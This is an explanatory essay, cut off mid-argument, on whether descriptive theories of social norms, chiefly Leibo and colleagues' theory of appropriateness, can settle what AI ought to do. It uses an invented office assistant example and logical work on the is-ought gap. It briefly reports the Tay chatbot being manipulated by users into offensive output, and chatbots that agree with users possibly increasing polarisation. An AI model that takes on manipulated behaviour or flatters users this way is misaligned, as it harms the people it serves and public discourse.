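# Can a descriptive theory of norms tell us what AI ought to do?

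## What is the difference between describing a norm and endorsing it?

A descriptive theory of norms explains how a community's rules of conduct arise, how they spread and why people keep following them. Social scientists and philosophers have built many such theories, mostly to understand human societies, and some AI researchers now want to use one to guide machines. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues observe that people can live together without sharing objectives, and propose that AI should fit in with what the people around it treat as appropriate. In their theory, a norm is behaviour encouraged by a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctions. A convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and a sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval,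 from a frown to a prison term.

That definition applies to good and bad norms alike. It covers both honesty among accountants and silence among gangsters, which is what a social scientist would want. But it raises the question of whether we can work out what an AI ought to do from a theory built on such definitions, or whether we also need a moral premise.

A descriptive claim, such as "People in this town queue for the bus," states what people do, approve of or believe, and someone can make it without endorsing what it describes. A normative claim, such as "You ought to go to the back of the queue," states what someone ought to do or what is good, and whoever makes it does endorse it. Moral vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a claim is descriptive or normative. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) lists "Many people find deception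 to be unethical" as descriptive and "Lying is unethical" as normative. A survey could refute the first claim, but it is much less clear that one could refute the second.

### Two meanings of "ought"

People use the word "ought" (or "should") both to report a rule and to give a verdict on what to do. In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), the philosopher Philippa Foot discusses the etiquette rule that a guest should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applies even to a guest who thinks it is nonsense. Such a guest can say, without contradiction, "By the rules I should write a formal reply, and I'm going to send a text." Here "should" expresses the ought according to the norm, which is what a rule requires whether or not the speaker accepts the rule.

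Now suppose the caterer needs final numbers within the hour. "You ought to ring the host right away" is then a claim about what the guest ought to do all things considered, meaning what the guest has most reason to do after weighing every consideration, including good manners. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) draw a closely related contrast between "generic" and "authoritative" normativity. Some philosophers doubt that there is any such overall verdict, and think there is only what a person morally ought to do and what a person prudently ought to do, with no further ought that ranks them. This dispute matters little here, because someone who recognises only a moral ought still has to work out whether the rules of etiquette, or of an office, determine what a person morally ought to do.

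An office is where the ambiguity starts to matter for AI. Imagine one where colleagues usually ask a woman to take the notes at meetings. A woman who declines gets a cool look or a remark about team spirit, and a man who declines gets neither. The company buys an AI meeting assistant, and a manager tells it to choose a note-taker for each meeting in the appropriate way. (The case is invented, though researchers have documented uneven sharing of thankless tasks in real workplaces.)

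This office has a norm by the definition that Leibo and colleagues use, and the assistant could truthfully report that under the norm Priya should take the notes and Tom should not. That report doesn't settle whether the assistant ought to pick Priya. An employee who thinks the custom is unfair can accept the report as true and still object to the choice. The manager's instruction doesn't settle it either, since "appropriate" could mean "what people here approve of" or "what is all right to do", and the manager may never have thought about the difference.

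### Hume's request

The classic statement of the problem is a paragraph in Book III of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume was arguing against philosophers who held that reason alone can discover right and wrong. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, gives two examples: Samuel Clarke, who compared clear cases of good and evil to obvious truths of geometry, and John Locke, who thought morality was as open to demonstration as mathematics. Hume replied that morality moves people to act and reason alone does not, so morality cannot come from reason alone. He also thought that vice is not a fact an observer could find in an action. In his view, someone who examines a wilful murder from every side finds motives, passions and thoughts, but finds the vice only by looking inward, in a feeling of disapproval.

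Hume says that writers on morality start with "is" and "is not", making observations about God or human affairs, and then switch without notice to "ought" and "ought not". Since the ought "expresses some new relation or affirmation", Hume wants the writer to point it out, explain it, and give a reason for thinking that it "can be a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

Hume is asking for a missing step. He says the deduction "seems altogether inconceivable", but he offers no formal proof that nobody could supply the step, and later philosophers have tried. The apparent impossibility of reaching a normative conclusion from descriptive premises alone is now called the is-ought gap.

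Later in Book III, Hume himself offers something very like a descriptive theory of norms. He argues that justice, allegiance and good manners are "mere human contrivances for the interest of society" and that people approve of them out of sympathy with those who benefit. He evidently saw no conflict between explaining where norms come from and asking moralists to account for their oughts.

Applied to the office, the suspect inference goes like this:

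1. Colleagues here usually ask a woman to take the notes.
2. They disapprove of women who refuse.
3. Therefore the assistant ought to choose a woman.

Lines 1 and 2 describe what people do, so the "ought" in line 3 doesn't follow from them. The conclusion does follow if the manager adds "An AI ought to follow the norms of the office it works in". This is a bridge premise, meaning a normative premise that yields a normative conclusion when added to descriptive ones. The manager then has to defend that premise as a moral claim.

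Kim and colleagues raise two objections to a broader bridge premise, "machines ought to have our values". The first is that most people cheat a little, so machines that copied them would do harm. This objection is fair. The second is that people do not want to have all the values they observe in others, which Kim and colleagues take to make the premise self-defeating. That conclusion seems hasty, because "our values" might mean the values people endorse on reflection, which can differ from those their behaviour shows. Anyone who reads the premise this way must then explain how to find these reflective values, and observing behaviour will not be enough.

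### Moore's different complaint

Writers on AI often call the is-ought gap the "naturalistic fallacy". Kim and colleagues use the term this way, though their example ("Few people tell the truth", therefore "not telling the truth is ethical") is a case of Hume's problem. The usage continues in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), where AI agents attack and defend philosophical positions, and one adjudication uses the label for any conclusion about what ought to be that rests only on descriptive claims.

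The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore coined the phrase "naturalistic fallacy" in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for a different error, the view that goodness is the very same property as something else, such as pleasantness. His test, now known as the open-question argument, is to grant that a thing is pleasant and then ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "pleasant", the question would be as trivial as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. It does not seem trivial, so Moore concluded that goodness and pleasantness are distinct. The test also works on social approval. Someone who understands both "good" and "approved", and who grants that everyone in an office approves of women taking the notes, can still wonder whether it is good that women take them.

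The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) finds nothing like a consensus on how much the test proves. One influential objection is that "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance, so goodness might likewise be a natural property even if no definition reveals it. Moore's own account was also unstable. *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics* (Sinclair, 2019) finds at least three distinct theses in *Principia* that could be called "the naturalistic fallacy", and quotes Moore's later admission that the discussion there was "a mass of confusions", though with something true and important at its core.

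In *Naturalism*, Pigden explains why it matters to keep Hume and Moore apart. Hume's point is about inference, while Moore's is about what moral words mean and what moral properties are. Suppose "right" means "approved by one's community". Then Moore was wrong about "right", and the assistant can get from the office's approval to a verdict. Hume's point still holds, because the definition is an extra premise that anyone who doubts the verdict can challenge. But the fact that "ought" does not follow from "is" doesn't refute the view that moral facts are ultimately social facts.

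A critic who accuses a theorist of norms of the naturalistic fallacy may be making either of two complaints. One is that the theorist has left out a premise, which is easy to fix, at least formally. The other is that the theorist holds a false view of what goodness is, which is more serious and much harder for the critic to demonstrate.

### Choosing what an AI should aim at

AI developers supply the missing premise when they choose an alignment target, the standard that an AI's behaviour is meant to meet. In their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling distinguish a technical question from a normative one, as Gabriel does in earlier work. The technical question is how to make a system act reliably on a given set of values or instructions. The normative question is which values to encode and how to select them, given that people disagree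 about the right thing to do. Proposed targets include a user's instructions, intentions, preferences (as revealed by choices, or as they would be with better information), interests and values.

The two questions can be answered separately. Suppose engineers build an office assistant that predicts, without error, whom the staff would approve of as note-taker. They have answered the technical question for one target, the staff's approval. An employee who wanted everyone to take equal turns could object to that target but would have no complaint about the engineering.

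Broader slogans also leave the choice open. In "A Matter of Principle?" (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that neither "follow human intentions" nor "be helpful, honest and harmless" gives adequate guidance across the many settings where AI works. The meeting room illustrates why, since picking Priya helps Tom. Leibo and colleagues regard "alignment" as a less useful way to think about governing AI than "appropriateness". But if they want AI to behave appropriately, they have chosen appropriateness as their standard, and the normative question applies to it too.

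In practice the technical question can influence the normative one. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) discusses Gabriel's doubts about separating the two and notes that targets differ in the cost and reliability of the data they need. Data about what people approve of are comparatively easy to get. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, descriptive ethics has established datasets and measurement tools, but there is no comparable resource for what the various moral theories endorse. A developer might well come to favour the target that already has a dataset.

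A table of what utilitarianism requires in ten thousand cases would describe what ought to be done according to utilitarianism, but an AI developer would still have to decide whether to follow utilitarianism.

Data have this much influence because developers mostly train current systems on records of what people said, did and approved, and write out comparatively few rules. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, goes through the main methods:

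- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs and the system learns from which one they prefer.
- In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches behaviour and infers what goal would explain it.
- In Constitutional AI, developers do write down principles, but Spizzirri argues that the training signal is still descriptive, since it registers only whether an output matches them.

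The record of a person preferring output A to output B looks the same whether they acted on a deep conviction, acted on a passing whim, or went along with others. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of further behavioural data can resolve this ambiguity because of the is-ought gap, but this conflates a factual question with a normative one. A frank conversation might settle whether Priya takes the notes because she likes to or because she dreads the cool look. Whether her willingness would make it all right to keep giving her the job is a normative question, and Spizzirri is right that more behavioural data does not answer it.

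Someone therefore has to decide whether to treat the records as a standard, and developers make that decision even when they do not notice it. Kim and colleagues describe a robot wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. It learned good behaviour because the pedestrians were considerate. They suggest that the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people if it had been used on a crowded New York street. Choosing which pedestrians the wheelchair observed therefore involved judging whose behaviour it should copy.

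The Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare, poses the same choice on a larger scale. Respondents tended to favour saving more lives over fewer. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) report in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that respondents in poorer countries also tended to give more weight to the lives of people of higher status, a preference that Gabriel and Ghazavi consider hard to justify however many people hold it. An engineer who trains a car on the preference for saving more lives but filters out the preference for status is using a standard that did not come from the survey. An engineer who keeps both is also using such a standard, namely that whatever respondents prefer should count.

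The meeting assistant could begin as a forecasting tool. After training on two years of calendars and transcripts, it estimates how likely colleagues are to ask each person at a meeting to take the notes. It might give Priya a probability of 0.8 and Tom 0.05. These are descriptive claims, and they are accurate if they match what happens. Then someone connects the tool to the calendar so that whoever has the highest probability gets the job. The numbers haven't changed, but the company now uses Priya's 0.8 as a reason to give her the notes, and the meeting goes into next year's training data as another one where she took them.

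## What does the theory of appropriateness say, and where does it turn into advice?

The papers on appropriateness move from describing norms to recommending how developers should build AI. Something similar happened when someone at the company connected the forecasting tool to the calendar, which turned a description of the office into a policy for it. The descriptive part of the papers is unusually explicit, so it is possible to find the sentences where description turns into recommendation.

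An online index of the series, *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, starts with the long 2024 paper, which covers everything, and sorts the later ones under "Humans" and "Machines". Two of the later ones matter here. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, restate the theory of human behaviour and give no advice about AI. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, give a good deal of it. (Most of the authors work at Google DeepMind, and the 2025 paper carries a note that the opinions are their own.)

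### From precedent to norm

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* takes its account of convention from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On this account, a practice is a convention only if people repeat it mainly because of precedent, rather than because it works better than the alternatives. Decorating in red and green at Christmas qualifies, but using a carpenter's joint because it holds better than other joints doesn't, even if every carpenter learned it from another carpenter.

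The formal definition of sensitivity to convention uses a thought experiment about memory. Suppose someone says "hello" on meeting people, and we rewrite a fraction $f$ of their relevant memories so that everyone in them said "duck duck duck" instead. The person is sensitive to convention if rewriting all of the memories ($f = 1$) makes "hello" less likely and "duck duck duck" more likely, and if the new greeting becomes steadily more likely as $f$ rises. Carpentry is presumably less sensitive to convention, because a carpenter with rewritten memories would notice the furniture falling apart.

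Most conventions need several people to do their part, and the authors model the chance that everyone does so as the product of the individual chances. On that model, if ten people each do their part with probability 0.95, all ten do so only about 60% of the time. Conventions therefore last only where individuals reproduce them very reliably.

Sanctions work through memory too. Remembering that people disapproved of an action makes a person less likely to do it in a similar setting, even if the disapproval was directed at someone else. Someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully doesn't affect the prime minister, but does affect the friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave. This is one way a sanction differs from a reward in reinforcement learning, which is a number that the modeller supplies. Another is that people have to learn what counts as a sanction.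 When the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived in northern Canada, she repeatedly missed her Inuit hosts' warnings against public displays of emotion, and they had to use stronger ones.

For a norm, the conventional pattern of sanctions must also be widely shared. The authors call this "generic" scope, meaning that the pattern holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. Norms and conventions only partly overlap. Driving on the correct side of the road is both. Good woodworking technique can be a norm without being a convention, because people praise it but also have physical reasons to use it.

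The theory requires a norm to have generic scope. In the meeting assistant example, the eight colleagues' habit of asking Priya to take the notes qualifies because the pattern extends well beyond their office. If nobody elsewhere did anything similar, the habit would be a narrow convention, like one family's rule about washing hands on coming home. The 2024 paper cites Babcock and colleagues (2017), who found that people ask women more often than men to take on low-reward tasks, and that women more often volunteer for them and accept when asked.

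Narrow conventions also affect what is appropriate. Among friends in a pub, whose turn it is to pay depends on who bought the last round. An employee and a manager may have an understanding that the employee leaves early on Fridays to collect a child from school. An assistant that knew only how offices work in general would wrongly treat four o'clock on Friday as a good time for them to meet.

To explain why people respond to precedent and sanctions, the authors suppose that each human brain contains something like a large language model, trained on the surrounding culture. It produces behaviour by predicting the next step, which in effect means predicting what someone like oneself would do in the circumstances. The authors call this predictive pattern completion, and it replaces the economist's picture of a person who ranks the possible outcomes and picks the best.

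The authors also conjecture that groups with established norms tend to keep them and that newcomers tend to adopt them. The meeting assistant is such a newcomer, and each time it picks Priya it adds to the precedent.

### Norms that people can and cannot state

Explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, are norms that people can put into agreed words. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, can't be put into agreed words, though people mostly agree on who is standing too close. In the model, a person has to recall an explicit norm and then apply it, so it is like an instruction in a chatbot's prompt. An implicit norm is like something that training has built into the network itself. With enough repetition an explicit norm can become implicit, and people may end up endorsing a law they first obeyed only when someone was watching.

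Explicit and implicit norms can conflict. The 2024 paper gives the example of a road with a 65 mph sign where everyone expects drivers to do 75. A driver might keep to 65 one day and do 75 the next because someone honked, and the authors see no need for drivers to settle the matter permanently. The authors expect implicit norms usually to win in private, and laws to win where an enforcer is likely to notice. This predicts what drivers will do, but it does not settle which speed an engineer should program into a self-driving car.

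The note-taking norm is probably implicit, and the manager might sincerely deny that it exists. The company may well also have an explicit policy of equal treatment. If so, "the appropriate way" to choose a note-taker has at least two readings, even before anyone raises a moral objection.

### What the theory explains

The authors want the theory to account for five regularities, which they call context dependence, arbitrariness, automaticity, dynamism and sanctioning.

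- What is appropriate depends on the situation, on people's roles and on their culture. Someone may joke about their own father and still take offence when a friend agrees too warmly. In the model, all of these features feed into the prediction of what to do next.
- Norms are arbitrary in the sense that a community could have settled on different ones. They can still matter enormously to the people who hold them. Religious dissenters once accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. The explanation is that precedent can sustain almost any pattern, including almost any pattern of disapproval.
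- People usually act appropriately without thinking about it. They lower their voices indoors, for example, even when their minds are on something else. The model treats this as a short, highly probable prediction, and treats deliberation as a long chain of them.
- Norms can stay put for decades and then change fast. In an experiment by Centola and colleagues (2018), whole groups switched to a minority's convention once the minority passed about a quarter of the group. Each person who switches adds to the precedent for the next.
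- People keep norms going by showing approval and disapproval, mostly through mild means such as gossip.

The last of these is hardly an explanation. Leibo and colleagues call it "a direct consequence of how we defined norm". The other four explanations have more content, but there are rival theories. Rational-choice theories, which assume that people maximise some reward, can explain arbitrariness using games with several stable outcomes, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right. Leibo and colleagues accept that such theories explain many of the same facts, but claim that their own does so with fewer assumptions. Counting a network trained on an entire culture as a single assumption seems generous. The dispute matters little for this report's question, though, because a rational-choice theory of norms would be just as descriptive.

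Arbitrariness is the regularity that makes it hard to get guidance from the theory. According to the theory, the mechanisms behind norms "pose little constraint on their content", and nothing requires norms to be fair or efficient, except for some norms that cooperation depends on. Outside that exception, the fact that a norm exists is weak evidence that it is good.

The theory also extends to moral language. According to the 2024 paper, someone who announces that an act is moral asserts that the community approves of it, and the announcement works as a sanction by making listeners more likely to do it. This is a plausible account of what moral talk often does, but as an account of what it means, it has trouble with dissent. An employee who says it is wrong to keep asking women, in an office where everyone else approves, seems to be disagreeing with the office. On this account, the employee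 would just be wrong about what the office thinks. A defender of the theory could reply that the employee is speaking for some wider community that disapproves. That covers many cases, but not the first person to object to something that everyone else accepts.

The authors' recommendations face the same difficulty. They say that AI researchers should stop framing their task as alignment, but many researchers plainly don't approve of stopping. The authors are therefore trying to change what researchers approve of rather than reporting it, so they need to offer reasons.

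### Where the advice begins

The authors come closest to explaining how they see their advice in the closing discussion of the 2024 paper, where they say they have "mostly refrained" from specific recommendations. They describe their reasoning in general terms: humans represent appropriateness in a particular way, which gives it certain properties in society, and this implies that certain issues "should be taken into account" when people build, deploy and govern AI.

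That inference moves from description to advice at the word "should". It is hard to object to, mainly because the advice is so weak. A developer with almost any aim, even spreading propaganda with bots, should take into account how people react to inappropriate behaviour. Stronger advice would need to say what the developer ought to achieve.

In the same passage, the authors call on cognitive science to take on a "normative role" like that of economics or climate science, where researchers work out how best to grow the economy or protect the environment. The comparison is useful, but it may make their case harder to defend. An economist who recommends a policy to raise growth is advising people who want growth. Someone who thinks the country is rich enough can accept the economist's model and reject the recommendation. Cognitive science would need an aim of its own to play the same role.

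The authors supply the aim of collective flourishing, which they distinguish from mere peace. They describe it as involving "effective cooperation, societal adaptation, and continuous innovation and growth". Many people would endorse all of that, but a religious order that wants to hand on its way of life unchanged might value cooperation highly and have no interest in continuous innovation.

Leibo and colleagues raise this kind of objection against others in the 2025 paper. They borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, the detailed code of a particular community, and "thin" morality, a few principles meant to hold everywhere. They argue that attempts to build thin principles into AI always bring in thick assumptions. Even preventing human extinction, they say, stops being neutral once someone makes the goal concrete enough to act on, and they ask "Whose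 vision of a flourishing future is to serve as the model?" That is a fair question, and it also applies to collective flourishing. They might answer that flourishing is whatever allows many different visions to coexist, but growth and innovation go beyond coexistence.

The 2025 paper also contains the plainest "should" in the series. It argues that instead of asking how to align AI with human values, we should ask "How can we live together?" It objects that the alignment question presupposes a single coherent set of human values. But its own question presupposes that we want to live together, on terms that leave room for people who disagree. The question is about the means to that end, so a conqueror or a committed separatist could learn every fact in the theory and see no reason to ask it. Most readers share the end, so they can easily overlook that it is a premise.

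The authors come close to saying that one of their recommendations rests on their own commitments when they consider a law that would make chatbots scold users for impolite speech. They find this "relatively dystopian" in the liberal democracies where they live, but expect that people in some other societies would mind it less. They attribute their reaction to the strength of their own society's implicit norms, and then suggest looking for ways to make such tinkering harder. The theory can explain why people raised in liberal democracies react this way, but it gives people raised elsewhere no reason to agree. To defend the recommendation, the authors would have to appeal to something like the value of free speech.

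### The four design principles

The most definite advice is a set of four design principles in the 2025 paper. They describe a world with many specialised AI systems and no single standard of behaviour that applies to all of them.

1. Contextual grounding means giving an AI information about its surroundings, such as the region, the roles of the people present, current events and the time of day. The authors recognise that this collides with privacy, and they call for safeguards such as processing data on the user's own device.
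2. Community customisation lets different communities shape the norms of the AI they use, "while respecting broader societal constraints".
3. Continual adaptation means that the AI goes on learning after release from people's approval and disapproval.
4. Polycentric governance, an idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, spreads decisions about AI behaviour across users, app developers, platforms and regulators, whose authority overlaps.

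The principles fit the theory closely. Norms depend on context, so the AI needs to know its context. Norms also differ between communities and change over time, so communities need to be able to adjust the AI, and the AI needs to keep learning. Conventions exist at every scale from the family to the nation, so it makes sense to make decisions at several scales too. For someone who already wants AI to behave appropriately, this is sensible engineering advice.

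The theory's main example is a phone with two apps, one for technical support and one for writing comedy, both running on the same model. An off-colour joke might be fine in the comedy app and out of place in the support app. A user who opens the comedy app and then complains about jokes has no real grievance. The example is persuasive partly because the user chose which app to open. Priya made no such choice. She turned up to a meeting, and the AI applied a norm to her that it had learned from other people's behaviour.

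Whether the second principle protects Priya therefore depends on its qualification about "broader societal constraints". Suppose the staff want to customise the assistant so that it always picks a woman. If the country has a law against sex discrimination at work, that law is presumably one of these constraints and rules the customisation out. If the country has no such law, and public opinion sides with the office, it is hard to see what the constraint would be. The phrase could mean the constraints that a society has or those that it ought to have. Only the second reading reliably protects Priya, and it relies on a standard that the descriptive theory doesn't contain.

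Continual adaptation raises the question of whose approval should count. The 2024 paper discusses Tay, a chatbot that users manipulated into producing offensive language because it could not judge their credibility. The paper suggests more testing before release and a delay between learning a new norm and acting on it, and adds that an AI might rate its users to help decide which ones to learn from. These are reasonable defences against sabotage, but the office has no saboteurs. The cool looks that women get when they decline are sincere feedback from credible colleagues, and an assistant that learned from them would be working as intended.

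### Two arguments for the same design

The papers don't set out a step-by-step case for the four principles. At least two arguments are available, and they rest on different normative premises. The first can go by the name of the fitting-in argument:

1. What is appropriate differs from one context to another and changes over time. (Descriptive)
2. An AI can keep track of it only if it has information about its context, accepts adjustment by the people there, and goes on learning. (Descriptive)
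3. An AI ought to do what is appropriate in its context. (Normative)
4. Therefore developers ought to build AI that has this information, accepts this adjustment, and goes on learning.

Line 3 is the bridge premise. Something like it underlies the 2024 paper's stated practical topic, which is how to make AI systems "act and speak appropriately in as many contexts as possible".

The peacekeeping argument starts from disagreement:

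1. People in diverse societies disagree about basic values, and more information and discussion won't end all of these disagreements. (Descriptive)
2. Norms, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise stop disagreement from turning into destructive conflict. (Descriptive)
3. AI that imposed one standard on every community would weaken these mechanisms, while AI that adapted to communities under shared governance would help to sustain them. (Descriptive)
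4. Developers ought to design AI to sustain the mechanisms that keep conflict in check. (Normative)
5. Therefore developers ought to build AI that adapts to communities under shared governance.

This is closer to the language of the 2025 paper, where Leibo and colleagues want conflict management to replace moral unification as the guiding metaphor for AI safety.

Line 3 of the peacekeeping argument is a shaky empirical claim. An AI that adapts to every faction might harden the divisions between them. The 2024 paper itself raises the worry that chatbots which agree with their users could increase polarisation. It also reviews experiments in which researchers showed social media users more opposing views. Some of these had no effect on polarisation, and others increased it. So it isn't clear whether a more customised AI or a less customised one would do better.

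The two arguments recommend much the same systems, so a reader can easily switch from one normative premise to the other without noticing. Their recommendations differ when a local norm contributes to conflict. The Turkana, nomadic herders in northwest Kenya, periodically raid other groups for cattle, and their norms support taking part. Mathew and Boyd (2014), whose work the 2024 paper cites as evidence about sanctions, told people stories about a warrior who failed to contribute to the fighting. People were more willing to endorse penalties, such as refusing to lend the warrior an animal, when the cause was cowardice than when it was lack of skill.

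Suppose a young herder asks an AI adviser whether to join tomorrow's raid. The adviser should probably say yes under the fitting-in premise, since staying home without a good excuse would be inappropriate. Under the peacekeeping premise, it should work against the local norm by helping the herder find a way out of the raid or helping the two groups negotiate.

"Do what is appropriate" gives no answer if the relevant context includes the other group, as a defender of fitting in might argue it does. That group doesn't consider it appropriate for anyone to take their cattle, so the context then contains two sets of norms that disagree. Anyone who chooses the wider context because it leads to less bloodshed is adopting the peacekeeping premise.

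The same split can occur in an office. Suppose the company has a formal grievance procedure, but staff look down on anyone who uses it. Priya asks the assistant how to file a complaint about the note-taking. If the assistant ought to fit in, it should steer her towards dropping the matter. If it ought to sustain the mechanisms that manage conflict, it should explain the procedure, which is one of those mechanisms.

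Keeping the peace is not the same as being fair, however. If the women in the office put up with the custom and nobody complains, there is no open conflict to manage, and assigning the notes to Tom might start one. The peacekeeping premise counts against unfairness only where unfairness causes trouble. (The authors accept that appropriate behaviour can be morally wrong, so they would presumably not want to leave it there.)

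Both papers describe legitimacy as a matter of what people perceive. The 2024 paper observes that a society can function despite deep disagreement as long as those who lose out still regard the system as legitimate or cannot escape its institutions. In the 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues list perceived legitimacy as one source of stability, alongside coercion, self-interest and inertia. An office where women think the arrangements are fair overall may be no more stable than one where they have given up complaining. Preferring the first office requires a value other than stability. The authors do seem to hold one, since they name the alienation of losing groups, separately from open conflict, as a bad outcome to avoid.

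The best evidence of which argument Leibo and colleagues rely on is their explanation of why inappropriate AI behaviour matters. They say that it can cause social instability, erode public trust and provoke counterproductive regulation. This makes fitting in valuable mostly as a way of keeping the peace, so the fitting-in premise is probably best read as a rule of thumb that does not apply when a local norm causes conflict. On this reading, the adviser should not encourage the raid.

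But even the peacekeeping premise may not be the one the authors need. The 2024 paper mentions societies where people consider it inappropriate to discuss politics, and so never find out how many others dislike their authoritarian government. That silence limits conflict, possibly for a long time, but the authors still count it as damage to long-run collective flourishing. An AI built only to avoid conflict would change the subject whenever a user mentioned the government. To explain why that is wrong, the authors have to appeal to flourishing itself, and then they need to answer their own question about whose vision of it should serve as the model.

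## Can facts about a community's norms imply what an AI ought to do?

If facts about norms implied oughts, a full description of an office would settle what its AI ought to do, without any added moral premise. A defender of the theory of appropriateness then wouldn't have to argue about whose vision of flourishing should serve as the model. Whether these facts do imply oughts depends partly on logic and partly on what gives people reasons to act. Logicians have made good progress since 1960, but their results settle less than one might hope.

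### Tea-drinkers and hedgehogs

The logician Arthur Prior defended the is-ought gap in a book of 1949 and attacked it in a paper of 1960, "The Autonomy of Ethics". The attack starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. An either/or sentence is true whenever at least one half of it is true, so the premise implies that either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. (Prior was a New Zealander.)

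In a 2025 review of *Barriers to Entailment*, a book by the philosopher Gillian Russell, Charles Pigden sets out a dilemma. If the either/or sentence is normative, then a normative conclusion has followed from a descriptive premise. If it is descriptive, we can combine it with another descriptive sentence, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", and the two imply the normative conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

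This looks like a trick, and nobody could use it in practice, because someone who believes the either/or sentence only because the English drink tea will stop believing it on learning that they have given up tea. But it is hard to explain exactly what has gone wrong. Another of Prior's examples is closer to how people argue about norms. "Undertakers are church officers" implies "If church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent." In the same way, "Colleagues approve of picking Priya" implies "If the assistant ought to do whatever colleagues approve of, it ought to pick Priya." So a descriptive theory of norms can imply any number of ought-statements, provided that each is conditional. The "if" clause contains the bridge premise, and the theory gives us no way to remove it.

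Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, repaired the gap by distinguishing vacuous from non-vacuous expressions. The premise about tea also implies that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, and the inference stays valid whatever we put in the second half. Pigden calls an expression in the conclusion of a valid inference vacuous if we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the inference stays valid. The theorem is that a predicate can't occur non-vacuously in the conclusion unless it also occurs in the premises.

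The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that "ought to be shot" occurs only in the conclusion of a valid inference, and that replacing it with some other predicate would make the inference invalid. Because the premises don't contain "ought to be shot", we can interpret it to mean whatever the other predicate means without changing what the premises mean. Under that interpretation the premises could be true and the conclusion false, which contradicts the assumption that the original inference was valid.

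The proof applies beyond ethics, since it equally rules out drawing substantive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them. But it assumes that "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog". Many logicians instead treat "ought" as a logical operator, like "necessarily", which the proof doesn't cover. Gerhard Schurz (1997) proved a version that does. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden explains that if non-moral premises implied a partly moral conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godless", they would also imply a matching conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godly". An "ought" derived this way can't favour one action over another, so it can't help someone who has to program an assistant to pick either Priya or Tom.

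Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, tried a more general approach. They noticed that tricks like Prior's also seem to refute other principles that almost everyone accepts, such as that claims about the past don't imply claims about the future. Their repair uses models, which here are collections of possible situations, with one marked as actual and some marked as ideal. "The assistant ought to pick Priya" is true in a model if the assistant picks Priya in every ideal situation.

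We can use this to test the inference in the office example. We can take a model in which all the facts about the custom, such as who asks whom and who gets a cool look, hold in the actual situation. We can then keep the actual situation the same but mark a situation in which the assistant picks Tom as ideal. Every descriptive premise is still true, because none of them depends on which situations are ideal. But "The assistant ought to pick Priya" is now false, so it doesn't follow from the premises, and it still wouldn't if we added another two years of transcripts to them.

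Restall and Russell call a sentence descriptive if changing which situations are ideal can never make it false. They call it normative if, whenever it is true, changing which situations are ideal or adding new situations could make it false. Prior's either/or sentence is neither, because such changes can't make it false when the part about tea is true, but can when only the "ought" part is true. The dilemma relied on the assumption that every sentence is either descriptive or normative.

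Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, found a serious problem with this. "Every citizen ought to vote" is equivalent to "Everyone either is not a citizen or ought to vote", so by these definitions it isn't normative either, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Nor does the theorem apply to "Every AI ought to follow the norms of the office it works in", which is the kind of sentence we want to know about.

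Russell fixed this in *How to Prove Hume's Law* by counting a sentence as normative if, in at least one case, changing the ideal situations would turn it from true to false. Both the sentence about citizens and the one about AI then count as normative. With this definition, Hume's Law needs an exception. Descriptive premises don't imply a normative conclusion unless their truth already guarantees that no change to the ideal situations could make the conclusion false.

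The exception matters beyond Prior's tea example because many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can." If they are right, "The assistant cannot book someone who has left the company" implies "It is not the case that the assistant ought to book someone who has left the company." Facts can therefore show that an AI has no obligation to do something, but not which of the remaining options it ought to take.

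The gap, properly stated, is a theorem, but it is easy to read too much into it. Pigden points out in the review that an "ought" does not follow from an "is" for essentially the same reasons that a claim about the future does not follow from claims about the past. Nobody concludes that claims about the future aren't factual, and we still make forecasts. When we do, we assume, roughly, that the future will resemble the past, which logic doesn't guarantee but almost everyone accepts. The theorem leaves open the possibility that an equally acceptable assumption connects norms to oughts. If there is one, we could reasonably use it.

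### Can the meaning of a promise close the gap?

Such an assumption might come from the meanings of words. "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" isn't valid by its form alone. Pigden compares it with "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers," which has the same form. But the inference about Fritz is still a good one, because anyone who knows what "bachelor" means can supply the missing premise that bachelors have no wives. Perhaps the meanings of some descriptive words similarly allow us to infer an "ought".

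Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, argued that "promise" is one of them. The derivation has five lines:

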